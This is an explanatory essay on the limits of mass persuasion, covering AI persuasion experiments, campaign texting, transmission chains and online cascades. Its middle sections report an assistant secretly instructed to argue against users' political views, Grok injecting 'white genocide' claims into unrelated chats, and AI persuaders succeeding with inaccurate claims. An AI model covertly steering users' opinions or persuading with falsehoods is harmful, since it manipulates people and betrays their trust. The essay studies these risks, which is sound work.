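# What limits how far one highly persuasive source can change a society

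## What a source's reach is made of

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what a whole population believes or does through messages from one source, such as a preacher, a newspaper, a political party, a broadcaster or, more recently, an AI system. Two research traditions study it. Political scientists and psychologists run experiments on how a message affects the individual who receives it. Researchers in cultural evolution, a field that borrows its mathematical tools from population genetics, study how beliefs, stories and practices become more common, become rarer or change in a population as people learn them from one another.

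Conversational AI has made the difference between persuading individuals and changing a society more important. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems now change more minds in text conversation than championship debaters and professional canvassers do. Yet Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that durable change in public opinion will stay difficult at scale even when AI is everywhere. Both can be right, because changing public opinion across a society takes much more than winning individual conversations.

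### From one encounter to a population

The per-encounter effect of a message is the average change in belief or behaviour that one reading or conversation causes, compared with a control group of similar people who did not receive it. The control group is needed because some people would have changed anyway. A source's reach is the lasting change it causes in a whole population. Advertisers use "reach" for the number of people who see an advertisement. That number is closer to exposure, which is the share of a population that receives a message and attends to it.

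Suppose a dentist in a town of 10,000 adults gives an evening talk on flossing. Two hundred people come and listen, so exposure is 2%. The talk is superb: daily flossing rises by 30 percentage points more in the audience than among similar residents who stayed at home, which makes 60 new flossers. Half a year later most of them have lapsed, and a fifth of the change is left. That is 12 people, or 0.12% of the town. In general:

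direct reach = share exposed × average change among them × share of that change retained

For the talk, 0.02 × 30 points × 0.2 gives 0.12 points. If the dentist then sends a dull leaflet with everybody's water bill, half the town reads it, and it persuades 2 in 100 readers. With the same rate of lapsing, that gives 0.2 points, or 20 people still flossing after half a year. The leaflet is fifteen times less persuasive per encounter, but it leaves more people flossing than the talk does.

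Because the factors multiply, a value near zero for any one of them drags down the product, however large the others are. Some factors can also grow much more than others. Even a talk that converted all 200 listeners for life would leave 98% of the town unchanged, whereas going from the talk to the leaflet raised exposure twenty-five-fold. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that digital media generally work like this. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

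Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how far vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021 had lowered Americans' intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they tested 130 headlines on survey participants, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link. Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than unflagged stories, but drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, several of the most damaging from mainstream outlets, lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points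 for the flagged links.

That estimate multiplies only the first two factors and leaves out how long the doubts lasted. Its figure for the average change also comes from surveys in which participants were shown a headline, rather than from people scrolling past one. Still, errors of that kind would have to be large to close a 46-fold gap.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take the split between the first two factors from the political scientist John Zaller, who distinguished receiving a message from accepting it. They point out that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, similarly object that the usual experiment measures what happens once a persuasive conversation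 is under way, but such conversations rarely start by themselves.

The average change used in the multiplication has to be the change among people the source actually reaches, who may differ from the people in the experiment. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, their paid survey participants seemed more persuadable, or at least more willing to engage, than people who had come to the chatbot through an advertisement. If so, multiplying a survey result by the number of people who might see an advertisement would overstate direct reach, possibly by a lot.

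The third factor, retention, means little unless we know when it was measured. The dentist has 12 flossers after six months but might have two or none after ten years. Two claims about the same source's reach can therefore differ tenfold and both be correct if they refer to different times.

### What recipients pass on

So far the residents have only listened. They also talk to their families and neighbours, and this relay adds to direct reach. Say that every 10 people who keep flossing lead 5 others to take it up for good, and that those 5 influence others at the same rate. The original 12 become 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, which adds up to 24. With D for direct reach and R for the number of further lasting changes that each lasting change brings about:

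total reach = D + DR + DR² + … = D / (1 − R), as long as R is below 1

At R = 0.5, relay doubles the direct effect, and at R = 0.9 the effect is ten times as large. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the practice keeps spreading until no potential adopters are left. The size of the first audience then hardly matters. An obscure pamphlet with an R slightly above 1 will in time overtake a national broadcaster whose audience never mentions the programme.

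In practice, relay can happen without retention, since people repeat claims they do not believe, or talk about something excitedly for a week and then forget it. R can also change as the claim spreads, because the keenest potential converts tend to come first. And relay counts towards a source's reach only if the next person picks up roughly what the source intended, so it would not count if a resident came home from the talk and wrongly reported that dentists now recommend toothpicks.

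Three terms from the study of cultural evolution help describe what happened to the flossing advice. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from other people. Social learning is learning that is influenced by what others do or by things they have made. A cultural variant is one version of an idea, story or practice, so "floss daily" and "use a toothpick" are two variants of advice about teeth.

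Selection happens when people adopt some variants more often than others without altering them. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) illustrates this with baby names. Parents choose a name already in use and copy it exactly, so the number of children with each name changes over the years but the names don't. The choice may depend on the variant's qualities, how many people already have it, or who those people are. Transformation happens when people alter a variant as they adopt it. Most people who retell Cinderella, for example, rebuild the story from memory instead of repeating it word for word. Because they rebuild it in similar ways, the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep appearing.

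Selection and transformation can each leave a whole population with the same variant, but only selection depends on variety. If every newborn girl already gets the name Maria, parents have nothing to select from. Transformation can shift a population even when everyone starts with an identical version, as long as they all change it in the same direction. A broadcaster with a monopoly can nearly eliminate selection by keeping rival variants out of circulation, but the monopoly gives it no comparable control over how listeners change the message in their own minds.

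How closely people copy depends partly on what they are trying to do. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, contrast a child learning to tie shoelaces, who does best to imitate exactly, with an experienced cook, who adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. A student taking notes will correct the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking about it. They also note that a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to infer its meaning, since nobody can observe a meaning. This is a problem for anyone with a message, because people can copy the wording faithfully, but the aim usually depends on the meaning.

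Whether a message has survived also depends on the level of detail at which it is compared with the original. Acerbi and Mesoudi note that the plot of Cinderella passes from teller to teller largely intact, but the exact sentences almost never do. For a persuader, the level that matters is the least detailed one that still serves the aim. A dentist who wants neighbours to floss can accept that they garble the explanation of gum disease, as long as they floss. The founder of a school of philosophy has much more to lose from such garbling, because the teaching may depend on one distinction.

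### One speaker or many

In one-to-many transmission, a single teacher, celebrity or broadcaster passes a cultural variant to many learners. In person-to-person transmission, each learner gets it from someone nearby, such as a parent or friend, and may pass it on. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981), in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, classified such routes and modelled mathematically how each affects cultural change. A single influential figure can drive rapid change because a large audience can learn the new variant at once. The paper *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* contrasts this with the "many-to-one" pattern, in which a like-minded community acts together on each younger member, often producing uniformity and lasting traditions. Both patterns can affect the same person, as when a teenager hears a striking broadcast but also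 hears from everyone else in the village for years.

A broadcast reaches every listener one step from the original, while a message passed from person to person loses details at each retelling. If each teller keeps 80% of the details, about a third are left after five tellings and a tenth after ten. But a friend can pick the moment, knows what the hearer cares about and can answer an objection, and a broadcaster can do very little of that. Older communication research described information flowing from the media to local opinion leaders and from them to the wider public. A source that relied on these leaders got a friend's advantages only by letting them retell its message.

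A chatbot fits neither description well. Brinkmann and colleagues call chatbots a new mode of cultural transmission. One system can talk directly to millions of people and still adjust what it tells each of them as the conversation goes on. This is a form of tailoring, which means fitting a message to a person's traits, views or replies.

### Three proposed limits

Three mechanisms could keep a source's reach small even when each encounter with it has a large effect. The first is the transmission bottleneck, where only part of a message gets through because people have limited attention, memory and willingness to repeat things. The second is reinterpretation, a change in what people take a message to mean, which can happen even if the wording stays the same. The third is attraction, the tendency of an idea to drift towards forms that suit human minds or local circumstances as people repeatedly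 reconstruct it, whatever form the source first gave it.

Much of the harm that these mechanisms do to a message happens as people pass it on, and a source that could speak to everyone directly would depend much less on that. It could also ask listeners what they had understood and correct them, or return a month later to someone whose memory of the message had changed. It could build its case from what each listener already expected. A printed book can do none of this, and neither can a speech after the audience has left.

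Tailoring might still fail to change a whole society. A system that gives every listener a version they find agreeable may abandon the view it set out to spread, and so please many people but persuade few. Listeners who received different versions may also have no common message to repeat to one another. And tailoring does not by itself increase exposure, because people still have to start the conversation and stay in it long enough to hear the argument.

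## Direct persuasion and its limits in attention and time

When people do start a conversation with an AI system and stay in it, the system often changes their views substantially. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this effect in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and a persuader's effect is the number of points by which agreement rose above that group's.

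The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, had an effect of about 13 points. Their human rivals did less well:

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
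| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who came back for coaching spent another eight hours with a training tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

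A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

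The AI's advantage seems to lie in how much material it can present, so that advantage depends unusually heavily on someone being willing to read it. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and someone who skims only the first two lines of every reply probably gets little more from the AI than from a debater.

The effect extended beyond answers on a rating scale to actual donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

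### How much is left months later

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with their participants. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of those who had discussed policy proposals rated the proposals again. Among these people the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

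Only a seventh of the original change remained after ten months, but that is enough to rule out the suspicion that participants in such experiments just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since people are unlikely to keep that up for so long.

Shorter follow-ups suggest when the loss happens. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. After five weeks, 57% of its effect remained. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same initial effect, and 56% of that remained. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

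If opinions slipped back at a constant rate, a loss of six-sevenths over ten months would leave about 80% after five weeks. The measured figure is well below that, so most of the loss probably comes early and the rest fades more slowly. The comparison is rough because the topics, chatbots and participants were different. But *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which the effect of reading a piece of political writing halved within ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

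Their own experiments showed that a single short article or video clip from a partisan news channel can still have an effect a week later. Other research in their review, such as studies of campaign advertising, found that nearly all of the effect disappeared quite soon. They suggest that opinions slip back fastest where daily life keeps supplying information that conflicts with the message. If so, how long persuasion lasts depends on people's surroundings as well as on the persuader. Someone convinced by a chatbot of an obscure point about fishing quotas may never hear it contradicted, whereas someone who hears a chatbot praise a presidential candidate will come across several conflicting messages the same day.

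### Getting people to reply

A chatbot can persuade only people who reply to it. In 2026, campaigns in the United States sought replies on a large scale by texting voters and having an AI continue the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

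Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, so there is no way to tell whether the group's AI chatbot contributed.

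Companies that sell campaign texting sometimes give higher response rates. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at one such firm puts the rate at 5–10%. He also says the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texts the same people several times.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), citing CBS News, reports a response rate of 1.7% in a single midterm campaign. Of the voters who responded, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

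With a response rate and a per-encounter effect, we can estimate what such a campaign does to the whole list of people it texts. Take the 1.7% and suppose that everyone who replies moves as far as the participants in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues did:

at once: 0.017 × 12.9 points = 0.22 points

after five to ten months: 0.017 × 1.9 points = 0.03 points

That is the average movement across the list, on a scale of 0 to 100. It assumes that people who reply to a campaign text respond like people in a paid study, but they may well not. Some will reply to ask the campaign to stop texting, and others will already be supporters with little room to move. If only the 15% or so who stay for a long conversation move by the full amount, the average falls to 0.03 points initially and 0.005 later. The estimate could also be too low, since a voter who writes back without payment may be undecided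 and keen to hear an answer.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that audiences differ in size far more than messages differ in strength, and these numbers illustrate the point. In the experiments above, the AI was not quite three times as persuasive as an ordinary online worker, who was untrained and typing at normal speed. A campaign that got every voter to reply, instead of 1.7%, would multiply its effect by 59. That figure shows how much of the potential effect is lost when voters don't reply, rather than how much a campaign could recover, since nobody has found a stranger's message that everyone answers.

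Wide exposure also conflicts with persuasiveness. Content that spreads to millions is usually short, and a short message has no room for 37 factual claims. A campaign can buy brief attention from almost everybody or long attention from a few, but it has no obvious way to buy 14 minutes from a whole electorate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention.

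AI might also become better at getting voters to answer a first text. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human still writes and sends that text, and the AI takes over only when the voter answers. Campaigns have therefore hardly used AI at the step where they lose 98 or 99 people in a hundred. An AI might write a much better opening line, but it would have to compete with those of every other campaign. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she was getting up to five political messages a day.

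Money is less clearly an obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They used versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 that were about as persuasive as a campaign advertisement, so a stronger system might cost less per persuaded voter. They still judged the threat small at the time because campaigns could expand their usual methods much more easily.

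A hypothetical texting campaign shows how persuasion can be cheap and still not scale. Suppose each text costs 4 cents, 1.7% of recipients reply, and 13% of those who reply change sides. A thousand texts would then cost $40 and win about two voters, at roughly $18 each. But a list of a million numbers would yield only about 2,200 voters, and the campaign would then have nobody new to text, even with money left.

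Tadepalli looks for traces of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and an advertisement made with AI cannot answer a voter's questions. An effect of 0.22 points would also be too small to see in any election result, so failing to find one there is almost no evidence of how persuasive the chatbots were with the few people who talked to them.

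### Persuasion inside an assistant people already use

Unlike a campaign text from a stranger, an assistant that people open every day to plan meals or fix spreadsheets already has their attention. The company behind it could in principle slip political arguments into the conversation, and Velez and colleagues tested how well that would work.

They built their own assistant, with web search, voice mode and most of the other features of the commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Even this was a lesson in exposure. The researchers invited 4.97 million people by email and offered payment, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from the assistant they used before, and they had four weeks to get used to the new one. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

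- The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody without conditions. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, and then, as part of the final survey, talked once with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

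Universal basic income should have been an easy case, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it connects with everyday subjects such as jobs, taxes and AI's effect on both. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. After eight weeks, 40% of the group still hadn't encountered a single mention, even though participants earned $4 for every week in which they held ten conversations. The assistant had raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

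Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the stealth group shifted by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the single-conversation group shifted by 21.

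The 40% of people whom the message never reached explain only a small part of the tenfold difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction influenced people only through such conversations, its whole effect came from about half the group, and the effect on that half was about twice the average, or 0.068 standard deviations. This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Whether people heard the message therefore accounts for a factor of two, and a factor of about five remains among those who did hear it.

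Part of the remainder is probably because people received so little of the message. Stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This resembles the result for the AI that had to write like a debater, except that the reader here had come to talk about something else. Fading probably contributed too. Among people whose conversation had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received the message was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. The researchers warn against interpreting that estimate as causal, since people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

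The third of participants predicted to give the assistant the most openings changed their opinions no more than the third predicted to give the fewest, even though they went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78. The researchers based these predictions on conversations from the first four weeks. Weak models or a badly written instruction cannot fully explain the small effect of stealth persuasion on basic income, because a similar instruction had an effect five times as large, 0.168 standard deviations, when the researchers told people to discuss social media.

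Users in the stealth group were also more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations in each case. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by a similar amount. These differences are small, and participants did not trust the assistant measurably less or send it measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks, though the weekly payment may have kept them there. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still care about a slight drop in willingness to keep using its product.

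Subtle persuasion has little effect, but a manipulator who pushes harder is easier to detect. For example, in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments, and newspapers reported it.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers changed only what the model read before each conversation, whereas a company could train the model to be more persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only a month and knew the study might expose them to persuasive material. On the other hand, the payments and added features created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would, and people would presumably be harder to persuade on subjects where they already have strong loyalties. The researchers had planned another survey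 four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.034 effect lasted.

### Whether people are on their guard

Attention and forgetting can keep an effect small even if nobody resists. Some psychologists think that people do resist, and that they are good at it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) observes that communication can persist in a species only if listeners gain from it on average, and they would stop gaining if speakers could make them believe anything. The paper concludes that humans must have evolved ways of checking what others tell them, which it calls epistemic vigilance.

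Some of the checks concern the speaker's competence and goodwill toward the listener, and others concern the content. A claim that fits what the listener already believes is easily accepted, while one that doesn't needs a trusted speaker or a good argument. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, applied the idea to propaganda, advertising and demagogues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that mass persuasion mostly fails, and that when it seems to succeed, people have usually heard what they were already inclined to think.

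That would explain rather well why persuasion is weak at the level of a whole society. Within the conversations, though, the checks had little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-check on what the persuaders had written. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and they were also associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

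Knowing who was speaking, or why, also did little to protect people from persuasion. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and it was equally persuasive either way. In the experiment on basic income, people who had the open conversation were far more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, but they still changed their minds.

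A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that people can't catch a false statistic about British housing policy unless they know roughly what the true figure is, and most don't. The theory predicts that people will reject claims that conflict with their beliefs, but a made-up number on an unfamiliar subject doesn't conflict with any. Participants also had no history with their partner, and being wrong would have no consequences for them. Finally, vigilant people should still accept good arguments, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of gullibility.

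With these replies, the theory can still hold, but it implies much less protection than it seemed to. If people can check only what they already know something about, a source can freely mislead them about everything else, including most of public policy. Existing opinions also offered little protection. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader.

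Vigilance may protect people more before a conversation starts than during it. Ignoring a text from an unknown number is an easy and effective check on the speaker. The woman in Cleveland told NPR about such messages that "you really can't tell who they're coming from". But people also ignore texts because they are cooking, and a response rate of 1.7% doesn't show whether the other 98.3% were suspicious or busy. The difference matters to a persuader because a trusted sender should be able to overcome suspicion but not lack of interest. Velez and colleagues did find a larger effect among participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand, 0.060 standard deviations against 0.021 among the rest, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

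### When a small shift is enough

The evidence on exposure and decay supports the doubts of Nyhan and colleagues about durable change. However, a change in opinion can affect an election if it lasts only until people have voted. A source that makes its case in the final days loses little of its effect to forgetting, and the result stands for years even if everyone it persuaded soon changes their mind.

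A small change can also decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The imaginary campaign that won 2,200 voters from a list of a million would have been more than enough to reverse that result. Velez and colleagues likewise regard their own result as small but potentially important in a close race.

Suppose that 40% of voters use one company's assistant and half of those users prefer the candidate the company opposes. If stealth persuasion converts 1 in 100 of that half, the candidate loses 0.2% of the vote to the other side. The margin then changes by 0.4 percentage points, and some elections are closer than that. Both the share of users and the conversion rate are generous assumptions. The measured 1-point shift was uncertain and concerned a subject on which few people had firm views.

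In a race that close, rain on polling day could also decide the outcome, so the argument shows that a small effect can matter, but not that AI is especially dangerous. Unlike the weather, however, an assistant can be deliberately used to favor one side. The same company could also try this at every election, so it would not need to know in advance which ones would be close.

A related reply is that the shortage of attention that makes campaign texts fail is much less severe for assistants. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. An assistant that waits for users to raise the subject does not have to bring it up unprompted, and it can answer at the length that makes AI persuasive. Such conversations are a small share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American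 conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% contained a request for a voting recommendation. At that lower rate, however, a hundred million conversations would still include 10,000 such requests.

Who makes those requests matters as much as how many there are. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. But someone who asks an assistant how to vote has presumably not made up their mind. No experiment has yet measured how far a biased answer would move that person. The stealth experiment is not a substitute, because its assistant mostly had to introduce a subject that the user had not asked about.

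A company that slanted such answers would be easier to catch than a canvasser on a doorstep, because the bias would be in the text of its replies, where outsiders can look for it. Researchers could ask an assistant the same political questions every week and compare the answers. They would notice a new lean towards one candidate well before anyone could detect its effect on voters.

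## What is lost when a message is passed on

The estimates so far count only the people a source reaches directly. How much others add by passing the message on depends on how many of them do so and how persuasive their versions are.

Psychologists study those versions using what they now call a transmission chain. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described giving a participant a Native American story to read and then reproduce from memory. The next participant read that reproduction and wrote another, and so on. The story gradually came to fit the expectations of its British readers. Because the experimenter keeps every version, they can see at which step a detail disappeared, changed or first appeared. Researchers can also run many chains from the same text. One chain may lose a detail because a participant was tired, but if nearly all of them lose it,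 the detail is probably hard to remember or not worth repeating.

As Acerbi (2022) notes in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, participants in these experiments generally can't choose whether to pass the story on. The experimenter also gives each of them a reader or listener who has to pay attention. These experiments therefore show what happens to a message when people repeat it, but not how often they would choose to repeat it.

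### Ten conversations about a chemical

Many chains use written stories, but in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people talk to each other, which is closer to how news of a health scare spreads. The first participant in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of the dangers of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical that has been used in soap and toothpaste. A second participant then came in, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The first participant left, the second told a third about triclosan, and so on for up to ten people. Only one participant had heard of triclosan before, and that person couldn't answer basic questions about it.

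The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the transcripts, such as a suspected link with heart disease in mice, and followed each one along the chains. In the chain they describe most fully, the first conversation contained 30 pieces. Thirteen came up in the second conversation and three in the last, and speakers had distorted all three. People along the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end.

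Across all the chains, the heaviest losses came in the first two steps. After that, each remaining piece of information had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at each step, the same rate assumed in the earlier example of tellers who keep 80% of the details. All kinds of information disappeared at similar rates, including side effects, personal anecdotes and lists of products containing triclosan.

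The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the pieces of information in one chain's first conversation were missing from another's. By the tenth conversation, 87% were. One chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage. This would be a problem for a source that needed everyone to know the same few facts, because after ten conversations people knew very little, and what they knew differed between chains.

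Judgments about the danger lasted better. The researchers labelled every sentence from the better-informed speaker as alarming, reassuring or neutral. All three kinds became rarer along the chains, the reassuring ones fastest. By the tenth conversation, about 24% of the alarming sentences and 11% of the reassuring ones were left, according to the researchers' fitted curves. Speakers tended to tilt the message towards their own view. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous dropped more of the reassuring statements and kept or added more of the alarming ones, though this relation was weak (correlation 0.25). Listeners' ratings of the danger then moved towards the balance of what they had heard.

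A judgment could outlast the facts behind it. Someone who has forgotten the study on mice may still remember that triclosan sounded nasty, and almost any alarming detail will get that across to the next person. But once a speaker forgets a percentage or a date, the listener can't work it out from the rest of the conversation.

It is less clear whether the judgment at the end of the chains came from the articles or from the participants. The participants were already wary. Their views on chemicals in food and cosmetics averaged about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A chain of wary people might end with an alarming message even if hardly anything from the articles was passed on. All 15 chains started from the same articles, so none had a more reassuring start for comparison.

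The evidence that listeners influenced one another is also weaker than it looks. The researchers found a correlation of 0.55 between each person's change in rating and the gap between the message and that person's first rating. But the first rating is used to calculate both quantities. Someone who happened to give an unusually high first rating would probably hear a message below it and give a lower rating afterwards, even if the conversation had no influence.

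Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains on a computer, using a simple rule for how a listener responds:

new judgment = starting judgment + s × (message − starting judgment)

Here s is the share of the gap that the listener closes. The estimate was 0.45, within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 from earlier studies. Each simulated person also added or dropped statements to suit their new judgment before passing the message on. When everyone in the chain started out very worried, a balanced message soon became alarming and eventually had no effect on anyone's judgment.

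In a simplified version, everyone starts with a worry level of 0.65 and a source sends out a reassuring message with a value of 0.20. Each listener moves 45% of the way towards the message they hear, so the first moves to 0.65 + 0.45 × (0.20 − 0.65), or about 0.45. If each listener's retelling is exactly as worrying as their new judgment, the second listener moves only to 0.56 and the third to 0.61. The source has lowered the first person's worry by 0.20, the second's by 0.09 and the third's by 0.04, so each retelling keeps 45% of the previous effect. The effect fades even though nobody in the chain is stubborn, because every new listener starts from the same view. This also helps to explain why retold ideas drift towards familiar forms.

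### Retelling and forwarding

Much of what people pass on today doesn't depend on memory. Someone who forwards an article changes none of its words and doesn't even have to understand it. Exact copying prevents the kind of distortion seen in the triclosan chains, but people still choose what to share.

Acerbi used the same short texts to compare retelling a story with sharing it online. In one experiment, 1,080 people in 360 chains of three rewrote a text as if retelling it to a friend. In the other, 1,200 people read the texts and said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends on their favourite social network. Each text had a plain version and a version with one detail meant to make it more memorable. For example, a report of a hospital outbreak said either that touch could spread the disease or that the likely source was faeces in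 the toilets.

In the two experiments, people retold a story more completely and were more willing to share it when it included a negative detail. A threatening detail helped with retelling but made no clear difference to sharing. A disgusting detail helped with neither, and people who could share anonymously preferred the version without it.

One explanation is that threats are easy to remember, which matters only to people who have to remember the story. Someone deciding whether to share it online may think more about how it will make them look. Acerbi cautiously suggests that online sharing may therefore depend less on threatening content than word of mouth does. The evidence is weak because there was only one story for each kind of detail, and people said what they would share without actually sharing anything.

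Study participants said they would pass on a story in 27% of cases when they could do it anonymously, and in 18% when their friends would see it. A forwarded article arrives with every fact intact, but the recipient may never open it, whereas people do hear a friend's garbled account of the same article over lunch.

### How far messages travel online

Forwarding leaves records, so researchers can measure how far messages travel. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) traced the spread of seven online products and kinds of content, including news links on Twitter, a paid phone service, and a game that asked each player to tell at least three other people about it. They define a cascade as one person who adopts something independently, plus everyone who then adopts it because of that person, directly or through others.

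Depending on the product, between 73% and about 95% of cascades never spread beyond the first person. The average size was between 1.1 and 1.4 people.

The researchers looked for a few enormous cascades that averages like these could hide and that mattered more than all the rest together, but didn't find them. Fewer than 10% of adoptions belonged to cascades of more than ten people, and 94–99% were by first adopters or people one step away from them. Bird flu, by contrast, has probably jumped to humans many times and infected almost nobody, but it may have caused the 1918 pandemic, with 500 million infections.

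To find more of the rare large cascades, Goel, Anderson and colleagues traced about a billion cascades of videos, pictures, news stories and petitions posted on Twitter in 2011 and 2012 (*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, 2016). Cascades had 1.3 posts on average, counting the original, so ten original posts led to three reposts. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

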